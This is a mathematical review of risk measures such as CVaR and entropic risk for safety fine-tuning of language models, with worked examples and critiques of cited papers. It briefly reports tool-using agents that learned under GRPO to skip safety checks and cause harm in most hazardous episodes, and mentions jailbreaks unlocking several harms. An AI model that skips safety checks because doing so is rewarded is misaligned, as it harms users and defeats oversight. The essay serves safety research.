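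Diversification therefore applies where losses add up, such as several kinds of harm in one conversation or the harms of many conversations in a day. Even there, it helps only if the failures don't coincide. Majumdar and Pavone add an axiom for this, *comonotone additivity*: if two losses never move in opposite directions, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. Diversification would then not reduce the measured risk of two harms that the same jailbreak always unlocks together. They are less sure what diversification means when tasks can't be separated, as for a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning and another for looking the wrong way.

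### The weaker axiom of convexity

Föllmer and Schied kept monotonicity and translation invariance but replaced the other two axioms with *convexity*:

$$\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \le \lambda \rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Convexity means that the risk of a weighted average of two losses is at most the same weighted average of their risks: $\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y) \le \lambda\rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$ for $0 \le \lambda \le 1$. Every coherent measure is convex, because subadditivity bounds the left-hand side by $\rho(\lambda X) + \rho((1-\lambda)Y)$, and positive homogeneity lets us take out $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Conversely, a convex measure that is also positively homogeneous is subadditive, since $\rho(X+Y) = 2\rho(\tfrac12 X + \tfrac12 Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. The two definitions therefore differ only in that coherence requires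 positive homogeneity.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. Take two harms that always occur together, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 100. With $\theta = 0.01$, each harm has a risk of 1.7 on its own, but the two together have a risk of 6.2, more than the sum of 3.4. If two teams each set a risk budget for one of the harms, their budgets would therefore understate the combined risk. But a developer who worries about one jailbreak defeating several safeguards at once may want a measure that penalizes harms more when they occur together.

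### Reweighted probabilities and changing prompts

Coherent measures have a second description, which makes no mention of adding or scaling losses. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, as it is for texts of limited length, a measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

$$\rho(X) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

for some closed set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions over the outcomes. This is the *dual representation*. We reweight the outcomes in every way that $\mathcal{Q}$ allows, work out the average loss each time, and keep the highest. Subadditivity follows because a single reweighting has to serve for both losses in $X+Y$, whereas $\rho(X)$ and $\rho(Y)$ can each use the one that is worst for them.

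For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was under the original distribution. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 100 times. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (Pichler, 2018) shows this result in different notation.

This is useful when the mix of prompts shifts after deployment. Suppose again that 1% of prompts are hostile and that half of the replies to them have a loss of 10, so the pooled CVaR is 5. If hostile prompts became 100 times as common, they would make up all the traffic, and the average loss would also be 5. More generally, as long as the model stays the same and no prompt becomes more than 100 times as common, the average loss after deployment can't exceed the CVaR under the original mix.

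The bound can be loose. If every prompt has the same 0.1% chance of a reply with a loss of 10, no change in the prompts can move the average loss from 0.01. But the CVaR is 1, because $\mathcal{Q}$ also allows the model's own bad replies to become 100 times as likely. More seriously, a prompt with zero probability under the original distribution still has zero probability after reweighting, so the bound offers no protection against a kind of jailbreak that the training distribution leaves out.

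For a convex measure, the maximum runs over all distributions, and each one carries a charge $a(Q)$:

$$\rho(X) = \max_{Q}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - a(Q)\big).$$

A convex risk measure is coherent if its penalty on each alternative distribution $Q$ is always either zero or infinite. For entropic risk, the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)/\theta$, where $P$ is the original distribution, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \rho(X) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)/\theta$. This bound weakens gradually as the traffic moves away from $P$, whereas CVaR's guarantee stops at a fixed limit. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, count this robustness to a wrong probability model among the most appealing properties of convex measures. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likens the formula to a stress test, in which an institution estimates its expected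 losses under a range of bad scenarios.

### Building coherent measures from CVaR

The four axioms allow $\mathcal{Q}$ to single out particular outcomes, for example by giving extra weight only to conversations about chemistry. A law-invariant measure can't do this because it depends only on the distribution of the loss. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, defend law invariance partly on the ground that we can infer only the distribution from observed losses. That is true of a list of harm scores, but a developer who also records the prompts has information beyond the distribution.

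Kusuoka proved in 2001 that law invariance leaves surprisingly few coherent measures. Under a mild continuity condition, and provided the outcomes can include a continuous random number, every one of them has the form

$$\rho(X) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_a(X)\, \mu(da),$$

where $a$ is a tail fraction and each $\mu$ is a set of weights that sum to one. One $\mu$ might put half the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes and half on the whole distribution. The measure is the highest such blend in the collection $\mathcal{M}$. A spectral measure needs only one blend. The collection is not unique, as *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) discusses, so two developers could write down different collections and still have the same measure.

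The theorem implies that every law-invariant coherent measure ranks policy C safest and policy A riskiest, although ties are possible, as with the average. The average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of outcomes is the smaller of 1,000 and $1/a$ for A, the smaller of 5 and $1/a$ for B, and 1 for C. For every $a$, A's average is never below B's, and B's is never below C's. Blending these figures preserves the order, and so does taking the highest blend. Entropic risk gives the same order, because law-invariant convex measures never assign a lower risk to a loss that is more spread out around the same mean. These measures can rank policies differently when the means differ. Replacing policy A with a certain loss of 2 raises the average loss from 1 to 2, but cuts the CVaR at the 1% level from 100 to 2.

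### Which measures satisfy which axioms

All the measures below are law-invariant.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex | Comonotone additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Value-at-risk | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
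| Spectral | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Distortion | yes | yes | yes | only if $g$ is concave | only if $g$ is concave | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Here $g$ is the function that a distortion measure applies to the probability of exceeding each loss level. Mean plus variance satisfies translation invariance, although Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing that axiom too. Adding a constant to every loss raises the mean by that constant and doesn't change the variance.

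### Coherence or only convexity

Papers on language models have begun to cite coherence in support of their risk measures. *SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harms, uses CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure and describes it as coherent. But it applies CVaR to the logarithm of a risk score, so the axioms hold on the logarithmic scale and need not hold for the underlying harm. *TRACER* (2026) scores the runs of AI agents with a mixture of a tail average and the largest absolute value, and offers a proof that this mixture is coherent. The proof works only if the scores are never negative. Even then, subadditivity concerns the sum of two sets of scores, and it is not obvious why anyone would add them.

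Coherence is more useful when several teams share a harm budget, because a developer who requires it can add up the teams' limits. It is also more useful when retraining a reward model may change the scale of its scores, because the developer can ignore the choice of units.

Blier-Wong and colleagues identify a different advantage of giving up homogeneity. In their setup, a fair coin decides which of two firms takes which of two losses. Before the toss, the firms can agree that whoever gets the smaller loss will pay the other a fixed sum. The new axiom requires that the best such payment reduce each firm's risk to the average of the two losses' separate risks. Together with monotonicity, aversion to spread and the rule that a guaranteed loss has a risk equal to its amount, this leaves a family that includes the average, CVaR and entropic risk. The family excludes value-at-risk and most spectral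 measures, including the average of the CVaRs for the worst half and the worst quarter of outcomes. The axiom has little moral weight for harm because, although two insurers of an AI developer could make such a payment, two injured users could not.

Within this family, the only measures that satisfy positive homogeneity are CVaR, the worst case, and mixtures of either with the average. The only ones that satisfy *fair-coin independence* are entropic risk and the average. Fair-coin independence requires that the ranking of two losses stay the same when each is replaced, with probability one half, by the same third loss. Only the average satisfies both conditions, so a developer who wants any risk aversion has to choose which condition to keep.

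For a language model, the third loss could be the loss on the half of the traffic that an update doesn't affect. Suppose half of all prompts are about cooking, and two candidate policies differ only on those. One has a 2% chance of a loss of 10 on each cooking prompt, and the other has a certain loss of 2. On cooking alone, their CVaRs at the 1% level are 10 and 2. Now suppose the other half of prompts are about chemistry, and 2% of the replies to them have a loss of 100. Those replies make up exactly the worst 1% of the total, so the pooled CVaR is 100 whichever cooking policy the developer picks. Under entropic risk, the policy with the lower risk on cooking alone also has the lower risk overall. A defender of CVaR could answer that the developer should fix the chemistry replies first, which is reasonable if they can be fixed.

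## Conditional value-at-risk: the average of the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, has the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_a(X)\,da,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_a(X)$ is the value-at-risk at tail fraction $a$. At $\alpha = 100\%$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. The three policies with the same average loss have these values:

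| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |

At $\alpha = 1\%$, a tenth of policy A's tail consists of disasters with a loss of 1,000 and the rest is harmless, so its CVaR is 100. At $\alpha = 20\%$, disasters make up only 0.5% of the tail, and CVaR falls to 5. Policy B has the same CVaR at this level because every output in its tail has a loss of 5, so the measure does not distinguish rare disasters from frequent moderate harm. Because CVaR is a plain average within the tail, even at $\alpha = 1\%$ policy A ties with a policy that has a loss of 100 in one conversation out of a hundred.

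Many papers use a shorter definition that gives the wrong value when outcomes tie. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines CVaR as the expected return given that the return is no better than the $\alpha$-quantile. For policy A at $\alpha = 1\%$, the quantile is a loss of 0. Every output is at least that bad, so the shorter definition averages all of them and gives 1 instead of 100. Harm scores often have many ties at zero, so anyone who computes CVaR from test results should average a fixed number of the worst outputs.

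### A threshold and a gradient

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution of a small minimization problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{v}\Big\{\, v + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-v)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(X-v)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $v$, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $v$ slightly adds to the first term and reduces the second at the rate $P(X>v)/\alpha$. The two effects balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of losses exceed $v$, so the best threshold is the value-at-risk. For policy A at $\alpha = 1\%$, $v = 0$ gives $0 + 100 \times 1 = 100$, while $v = 500$ gives $500 + 100 \times 0.5 = 550$.

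The formula is useful in training because, once $v$ is fixed, only an ordinary average remains. For any function $f$ of the reply $Y$ that does not itself depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(Y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x)\big],$$

because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Setting $f$ to the excess loss gives

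$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-v)_+\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x)\big].$$

The threshold $v$ also moves as the policy changes, but it already minimizes the expression, so a small movement has no first-order effect (provided the minimizer is unique). To lower the CVaR, training moves the policy against the gradient, which makes each reply above the threshold less likely, in proportion to how far it exceeds the threshold.

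Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published a version for sampled data in 2015. It replaces the expectation with an average over a batch and $v$ with the batch's quantile. In a batch of 1,000 replies with $\alpha = 1\%$ and no ties, the threshold is the tenth-largest loss. Nine replies exceed it, and the other 991 have no effect on the update. In a batch of 100, the threshold is the largest loss, so no reply exceeds it and the estimated gradient is always zero.

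### CVaR with a KL penalty

The same formula gives the derivative that the best policy under a KL penalty requires. Apart from a constant, $D(y) = (\ell(y) - v)_+/\alpha$, so

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q(y)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell(y)-v)_+}{\alpha\beta}\Big),$$

where $v$ is the value-at-risk of the trained policy. Replies with losses below $v$ keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Training scales down the odds of a reply above $v$ by a factor of $\exp(-(\ell(y)-v)/(\alpha\beta))$.

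Suppose $\beta = 10$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $v = 5$. Training on conditional value-at-risk doesn't change the odds of a reply with a loss of 4 relative to a harmless reply, but it cuts the odds of a reply with a loss of 6 by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training on the average loss with the same $\beta$ would cut the two replies' odds by factors of only 1.5 and 1.8.

Above the threshold, the KL coefficient is effectively $\alpha\beta$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 while keeping $\beta$ fixed therefore makes the pressure on the tail 100 times as strong. When $\alpha\beta$ is small, the trained policy is close to the reference policy with everything above $v$ deleted. The value of $v$ depends on how many of the reference policy's replies the developer can tolerate deleting.

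### The flat region

Zhai and colleagues showed that for a yes-or-no score with harm rate $p$, CVaR is $\min(1, p/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, it stays at 1 until the harm rate drops below 1%.

Above that rate, the threshold $v$ is 1 and no loss exceeds it, so the gradient is zero even when replies are harmful. In a batch of 400 replies, random variation can produce a nonzero update only if fewer than four are harmful, and at a 5% harm rate the chance of that is about two in a million.

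Below a rate of 1%, CVaR is 100 times the harm rate. For a yes-or-no score, CVaR is therefore either flat or a rescaled average, and a developer could get the same effect by minimizing average harm with a smaller KL coefficient. A graded score can also produce a flat region. If a judge rates harm from 0 to 10 and more than a fraction $\alpha$ of replies score 10, every reply in the tail has the same score.

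Greenberg and colleagues studied this problem in reinforcement learning before anyone applied CVaR to language models. They call a tail of identical outcomes a *tail barrier*. If it covers a fraction $b > \alpha$ of the outcomes, an update can escape it only when a batch happens to contain unusually few of them. They prove that the probability of escaping at any point in $n$ steps, with $N$ episodes per batch, is at most

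$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, a barrier of 25%, 400 episodes per batch and a million steps, this probability is below one in ten million. The resulting stagnation is called *blindness to success*, because the agent may already be succeeding in episodes that never enter the tail.

Their clearest example is a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. On the short path, a guard is present in 20% of episodes and subtracts a random amount that averages 32 points. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at $\alpha = 5\%$. An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, yet none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the agent had wandered until time ran out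 in all of the worst episodes, so each had a return of −32 and the gradient was zero, a problem that larger batches would not have solved.

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies:

- **Gradual tightening.** Training starts at $\alpha = 100\%$ and lowers $\alpha$ in a straight line until it reaches the target level, 80% of the way through. Early updates therefore use the successful episodes as well.
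- **A cross-entropy sampler.** A second procedure learns which conditions lead to the worst outcomes, such as a guard who charges a lot, and makes them more frequent in training. Weights on the episodes correct for the changed frequencies.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when gradual tightening and the sampler were used together. With only gradual tightening, it observed the long path succeeding but learned the short one, because most of its training had been close to risk-neutral. With only the sampler, it still missed the long path's successes.

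The combination also did well in two other simulations. In a driving task with $\alpha = 1\%$, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that occurred when the agent was trained on the average. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than training on the average, even when measured by CVaR. In a task of assigning servers to user requests, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more at peaks. The policies were tiny, with at most 32 units in a hidden layer, so these results are weak evidence of how well the remedies work in a language model.

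When fine-tuning, a developer can imitate the sampler by drawing more hostile prompts. But if a model gives a bad reply to an ordinary prompt one time in a thousand, choosing different prompts does not make that reply more frequent.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues adapted gradual tightening to language models. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it produces some good replies from the start.
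2. In each iteration, draw a batch of prompts, generate one reply to each, and score the replies with a fixed reward model.
3. For the first 30 iterations, train on the whole batch.
4. After that, discard a growing share of the highest-scoring replies, until only a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch is left.
5. Update the model on the remaining replies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and include the usual KL penalty.

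In the main experiment on film reviews, $\alpha$ was 40% and each batch had 128 replies, so the method eventually trained on only the worst 52. The schedule reached that level only for the last ten of 194 iterations.

The update only approximates the CVaR gradient. The exact gradient compares each tail reply with the threshold and makes all those above it less likely. PPO compares each reply with an estimate of the expected score, learned here only from the selected replies. A reply that is bad for the batch but mild compared with the rest of the tail may therefore become more likely.

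The models had to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone or possibly toxic texts without toxicity. On the film reviews with the most negative openings, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 before any fine-tuning. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written texts, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. The gain in sentiment is uncertain because the scores varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. The gains on the two toxicity tasks were smaller, but they were much larger than the variation between runs. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

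However, "worst" in these results refers to the prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues selected the prompts with the lowest scores and averaged the scores of the replies to them. A model could do well on this test and still give a terrible reply to one prompt in a thousand, even an innocent one. The experiments show that the method improves typical replies to hard prompts, but not that it removes rare severe outputs.

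The method also had a higher average score over all prompts than ordinary RLHF, 1.24 versus 1.01 for GPT-J. Ordinary RLHF aims to maximize that average, apart from the KL penalty, so a method that accepts a lower average to improve the worst cases should score lower. Concentrating on hard prompts may have made training faster, or the models may have moved further from the reference model, as their higher perplexity might suggest. In either case, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion.

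Chaudhary and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 while keeping the rest of the schedule the same raised the average review score from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Those levels are far from the worst 1%, which would be one or two replies in a batch of 128.

### Training at the wrong tail fraction

A model trained this way has a fixed $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues' *risk-conditioned RLHF* instead trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can choose $\alpha$ when the model is in use. A small gating network turns $\alpha$ into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. For their smallest model, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

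They also use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula instead of selecting the worst replies. A second small network, the *threshold network*, predicts $v$ from the prompt and $\alpha$. Training raises the prediction when more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the replies exceed it and lowers it when fewer do. The language model learns from how far each reply exceeds the predicted threshold. This makes the method easier to analyze, and Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point. But a policy in the flat region is already stationary, so the proof does not rule out getting stuck there. A prediction that is still too low could help for a while, since harmful replies would exceed it.

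In each iteration, the method draws 32 replies to each of eight prompts and picks $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At the strictest level, $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail for one prompt contains about three replies, whereas $\alpha = 0.01$ would correspond to only about a third of a reply.

To measure the effect of choosing the wrong $\alpha$, the same researchers trained separate Risk-Averse RLHF models at each level and tested all of them at other levels. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The safety task uses data from the Safe RLHF project, and the other is to write positive film reviews. Higher scores are better in both.

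| Trained at | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

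On the safety task, training at too large an $\alpha$ lowered the score on the worst 20% of replies by almost three points, but the score on the worst 80% did not drop when $\alpha$ was too small. On the reviews, the model trained at 0.9 did beat the one trained at 0.1 on the broader test. The difference was only 0.10, though, and the scores have standard deviations of about 0.25 over five runs, so this is weak evidence that training at a small $\alpha$ hurts broader performance. If these results carry over to other tasks, a smaller $\alpha$ is the safer choice for a developer who is unsure.

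The risk-conditioned model matched or slightly beat the best of the separate models in all four columns. Changing its input also had the intended effect. On the worst 20% of replies, the safety score was 8.55 with the input set to 0.16 and 6.12 with it set to 0.46. In one example, a user asked how to make a poison to kill their boss. At 0.2, the model refused and suggested talking to the boss. At 0.8, it also began with a refusal, but then recommended the supervision of a licensed professional.

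Appendices repeat the experiments on Pythia-2.8B and, for the safety task, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pattern is the same, with 8.59 against 5.68 for Llama in the worst 20%. But all 20 safety scores of the separately trained models are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and for Llama they are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to produce such uniform differences, especially with standard deviations of around 0.2. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, the larger models add little to the evidence.

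Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose $\alpha$. They report that no field has an accepted procedure, and that studies of energy systems often try standard values from 0.1 to 0.01. The mathematics above suggests limits in both directions. If $\alpha$ is much larger than the rate of severe harm, ordinary replies dilute the severe ones in the average, as happened with policy A at 20%. If $\alpha$ is smaller than the share of replies tied for the worst score, the gradient vanishes.

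### CVaR and group-based training

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several replies to the same prompt. It scores each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from that reply's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) extends the algorithm to objectives that aren't plain averages, and shows that an earlier CVaR method is a special case.

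Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how severe a loss is. If seven of the eight replies in a group have no loss and one has a loss of $L$, the bad reply lies $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, standard deviations from the mean whether $L$ is 10 or 1,000. A CVaR method would therefore have to calculate its threshold and excess losses before this rescaling.

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in AI agents that use software tools. Their tasks were harmless requests with a hidden hazard that occasionally made the direct approach catastrophic. Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the episodes in which the hazard was present. GRPO raised this rate to 99.7%, because skipping a safety check was usually rewarded. Even when the negative rewards were multiplied by four or eight, most of the hazardous episodes still ended in harm. Their own method reduced the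 rate to 66.5%, but it uses entropic risk rather than CVaR.

GRPO has a similar flat region. If all the replies in a group get the same score, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this "advantage collapse" as one of two ways safety training fails. CVaR needs even more variety, because the scores have to differ within the tail.

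Some researchers use CVaR only to test models. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trains a model with ordinary GRPO and a safety check, then reports the average outcome in the worst 10% of cases. Such a test can reveal failures that an average misses. *BCPPO* (2026) compares safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated control tasks, and 18 of its 175 trained policies met their budget for average cost but had a CVaR above it.

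Training on CVaR does not guarantee a better CVaR. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) tested teams of agents that defend a computer network. Agents trained with extra weight on the worst episodes had a catastrophic failure in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for agents trained on the average. They also had a lower average return in the worst tenth of episodes, which the extra weight should have improved.

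## Entropic risk: weighting outcomes by the exponential of their loss

CVaR weights all the losses in the tail equally and ignores the rest. Entropic risk has no such threshold. It counts every outcome, with a weight that grows exponentially with the loss:

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

A guaranteed loss of $c$ has an entropic risk of $c$, so the entropic risk of an uncertain loss is the guaranteed loss that is equally bad under this measure.

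For small $\theta$, replacing $e^{\theta X}$ with $1 + \theta X + \tfrac12\theta^2X^2$ and taking the logarithm gives

$$\rho_\theta(X) \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Entropic risk therefore approaches the average as $\theta$ goes to zero. As $\theta$ grows, it approaches the worst case. If the largest possible loss $L$ has probability $p$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ lies between $p\,e^{\theta L}$ and $e^{\theta L}$, so

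$$L - \frac{\log(1/p)}{\theta} \;\le\; \rho_\theta(X) \;\le\; L.$$

### Setting θ against the scale of harm

The three policies with the same average loss have these entropic risks:

| $\theta$ | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 27.5 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 314 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 931 | 1.22 | 1 |

Raising $\theta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies policy A's risk by more than 180 and hardly changes policy B's. Policy A's risk jumps because its lower bound, $1{,}000 - 6.9/\theta$, becomes positive once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.007. For policy A, whose variance is 999, the variance formula gives a risk of 1.5 at $\theta = 0.001$, which is roughly right, and 6 at $\theta = 0.01$, which is far too low.

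A developer who sets $\theta = 0.01$ would rather have a loss of 313 in every conversation than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 1,000. Over a million conversations, that means preferring a total loss of 313 million to a total loss of about 1 million. Few people would agree to this if the scores measured harm accurately.

Because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, the right $\theta$ also depends on the units of the harm score. For any $\lambda > 0$,

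$$\rho_\theta(\lambda X) = \lambda\,\rho_{\lambda\theta}(X),$$

so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying $\theta$ by ten. With $\theta = 0.001$, this change of units would raise policy A's risk from 1.72 to 3,137.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, suggest a rule for choosing $\theta$. They train a policy to maximize average return, measure the mean and variance of its returns, and set $\theta$ to at most the absolute value of the mean divided by the variance. For policy A the limit would be about 0.001. The rule adjusts correctly when the units change, but adding a constant to every score changes the mean and therefore the limit, even though entropic risk at a fixed $\theta$ would still rank policies the same way. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the limit would be arbitrary for learned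 scores.

Another approach is to ask what a limit on entropic risk guarantees. Since $e^{\theta t}P(X \ge t)$ cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$,

$$P(X \ge t) \le e^{-\theta\,(t - \rho_\theta(X))}.$$

For policy A at $\theta = 0.01$, this bounds the chance of a loss of 1,000 at 0.00105, just above the true value of 0.001. At $\theta = 0.001$ the bound is 0.37, which is useless. But the $\theta$ that gives a useful guarantee about disasters is also the one that implied an implausible trade between disasters and everyday harm.

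Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, find the best policy for every value of $\theta$ instead of fixing one value. They then choose among these policies with a measure that is easier to interpret, such as CVaR or the probability of crossing a threshold. This is feasible in a small planning problem because the best policy changes at only finitely many values of $\theta$. A language model developer would need either a separate training run for each value or a single model that takes $\theta$ as an input, similar to the model Liu and colleagues built, which takes the tail fraction of CVaR as an input.

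### The duality with KL divergence

Entropic risk is also the answer to a question about changed circumstances. Let $P$ be the original distribution of outcomes and write $M = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta X}]$. Define a *tilted* distribution $Q^*$ that multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\theta X}/M$. For any other distribution $Q$, the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \theta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \log M.$$

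Dividing by $\theta$ and rearranging,

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log M = \mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The left side is the entropic risk and does not depend on $Q$. The last term is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q^*$, so

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \max_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

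One can picture an adversary who makes bad outcomes more common but incurs a penalty for every departure from $P$. A larger $\theta$ lowers the penalty. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (Ramezani and Englard, 2025) uses this result to explain why training a generative model on entropic risk puts more weight on the examples the model fits worst.

For policy A at $\theta = 0.01$, the adversary raises the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 96%. At $\theta = 0.001$, the adversary raises it only to 0.27%. CVaR at the 1% level would raise the probability to 10%, because CVaR at that level allows each outcome to become at most 100 times as likely.

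### What ordinary fine-tuning maximizes

The same identity gives the best value that ordinary KL-penalized fine-tuning can reach. Replace the loss with the reward $r$, the original distribution with the reference policy $q$, and $\theta$ with $1/\beta$. The distribution $Q$ is now the trained policy $p$, and the developer chooses it instead of an adversary:

$$\max_p \big\{\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big\} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

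*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from an equivalent formula. At the optimum, the reward equals $\beta \log(p/q)$ plus a constant, which is the right-hand side above.

This is an entropic value, but it is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. It gives extra weight to the reference policy's best replies, because training can make a rare good reply common. In terms of losses, the lowest achievable value of average loss plus penalty is $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_q[e^{-X/\beta}]$. With $\beta = 100$, this is 0.10 if the reference policy is A, 0.98 if it is B and 1 if it is C. Policy A is the riskiest to deploy but the best starting point for training, because removing its rare disasters requires only a small change to its probabilities.

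The risk-seeking sign applies to the choice of starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning still averages the trained policy's losses, so it does not reward risk-taking. In practice, it may fail to find the improvement, because it can learn to avoid a severe output only after sampling one.

### The best policy for entropic risk

Now suppose the developer minimizes entropic risk plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The derivative of the risk with respect to the probability of reply $y$ is $D(y) = e^{\theta \ell(y)}/(\theta M)$, so the best policy satisfies

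$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(y)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{e^{\theta\ell(y)}}{\beta\theta M}\Big), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

The loss sits inside two exponentials. With $\theta = 0.01$, $\beta = 100$ and $M$ close to 1, training reduces the odds of a bad reply against a harmless one by these factors:

| Loss of the reply | Training on average loss | Training on entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
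| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
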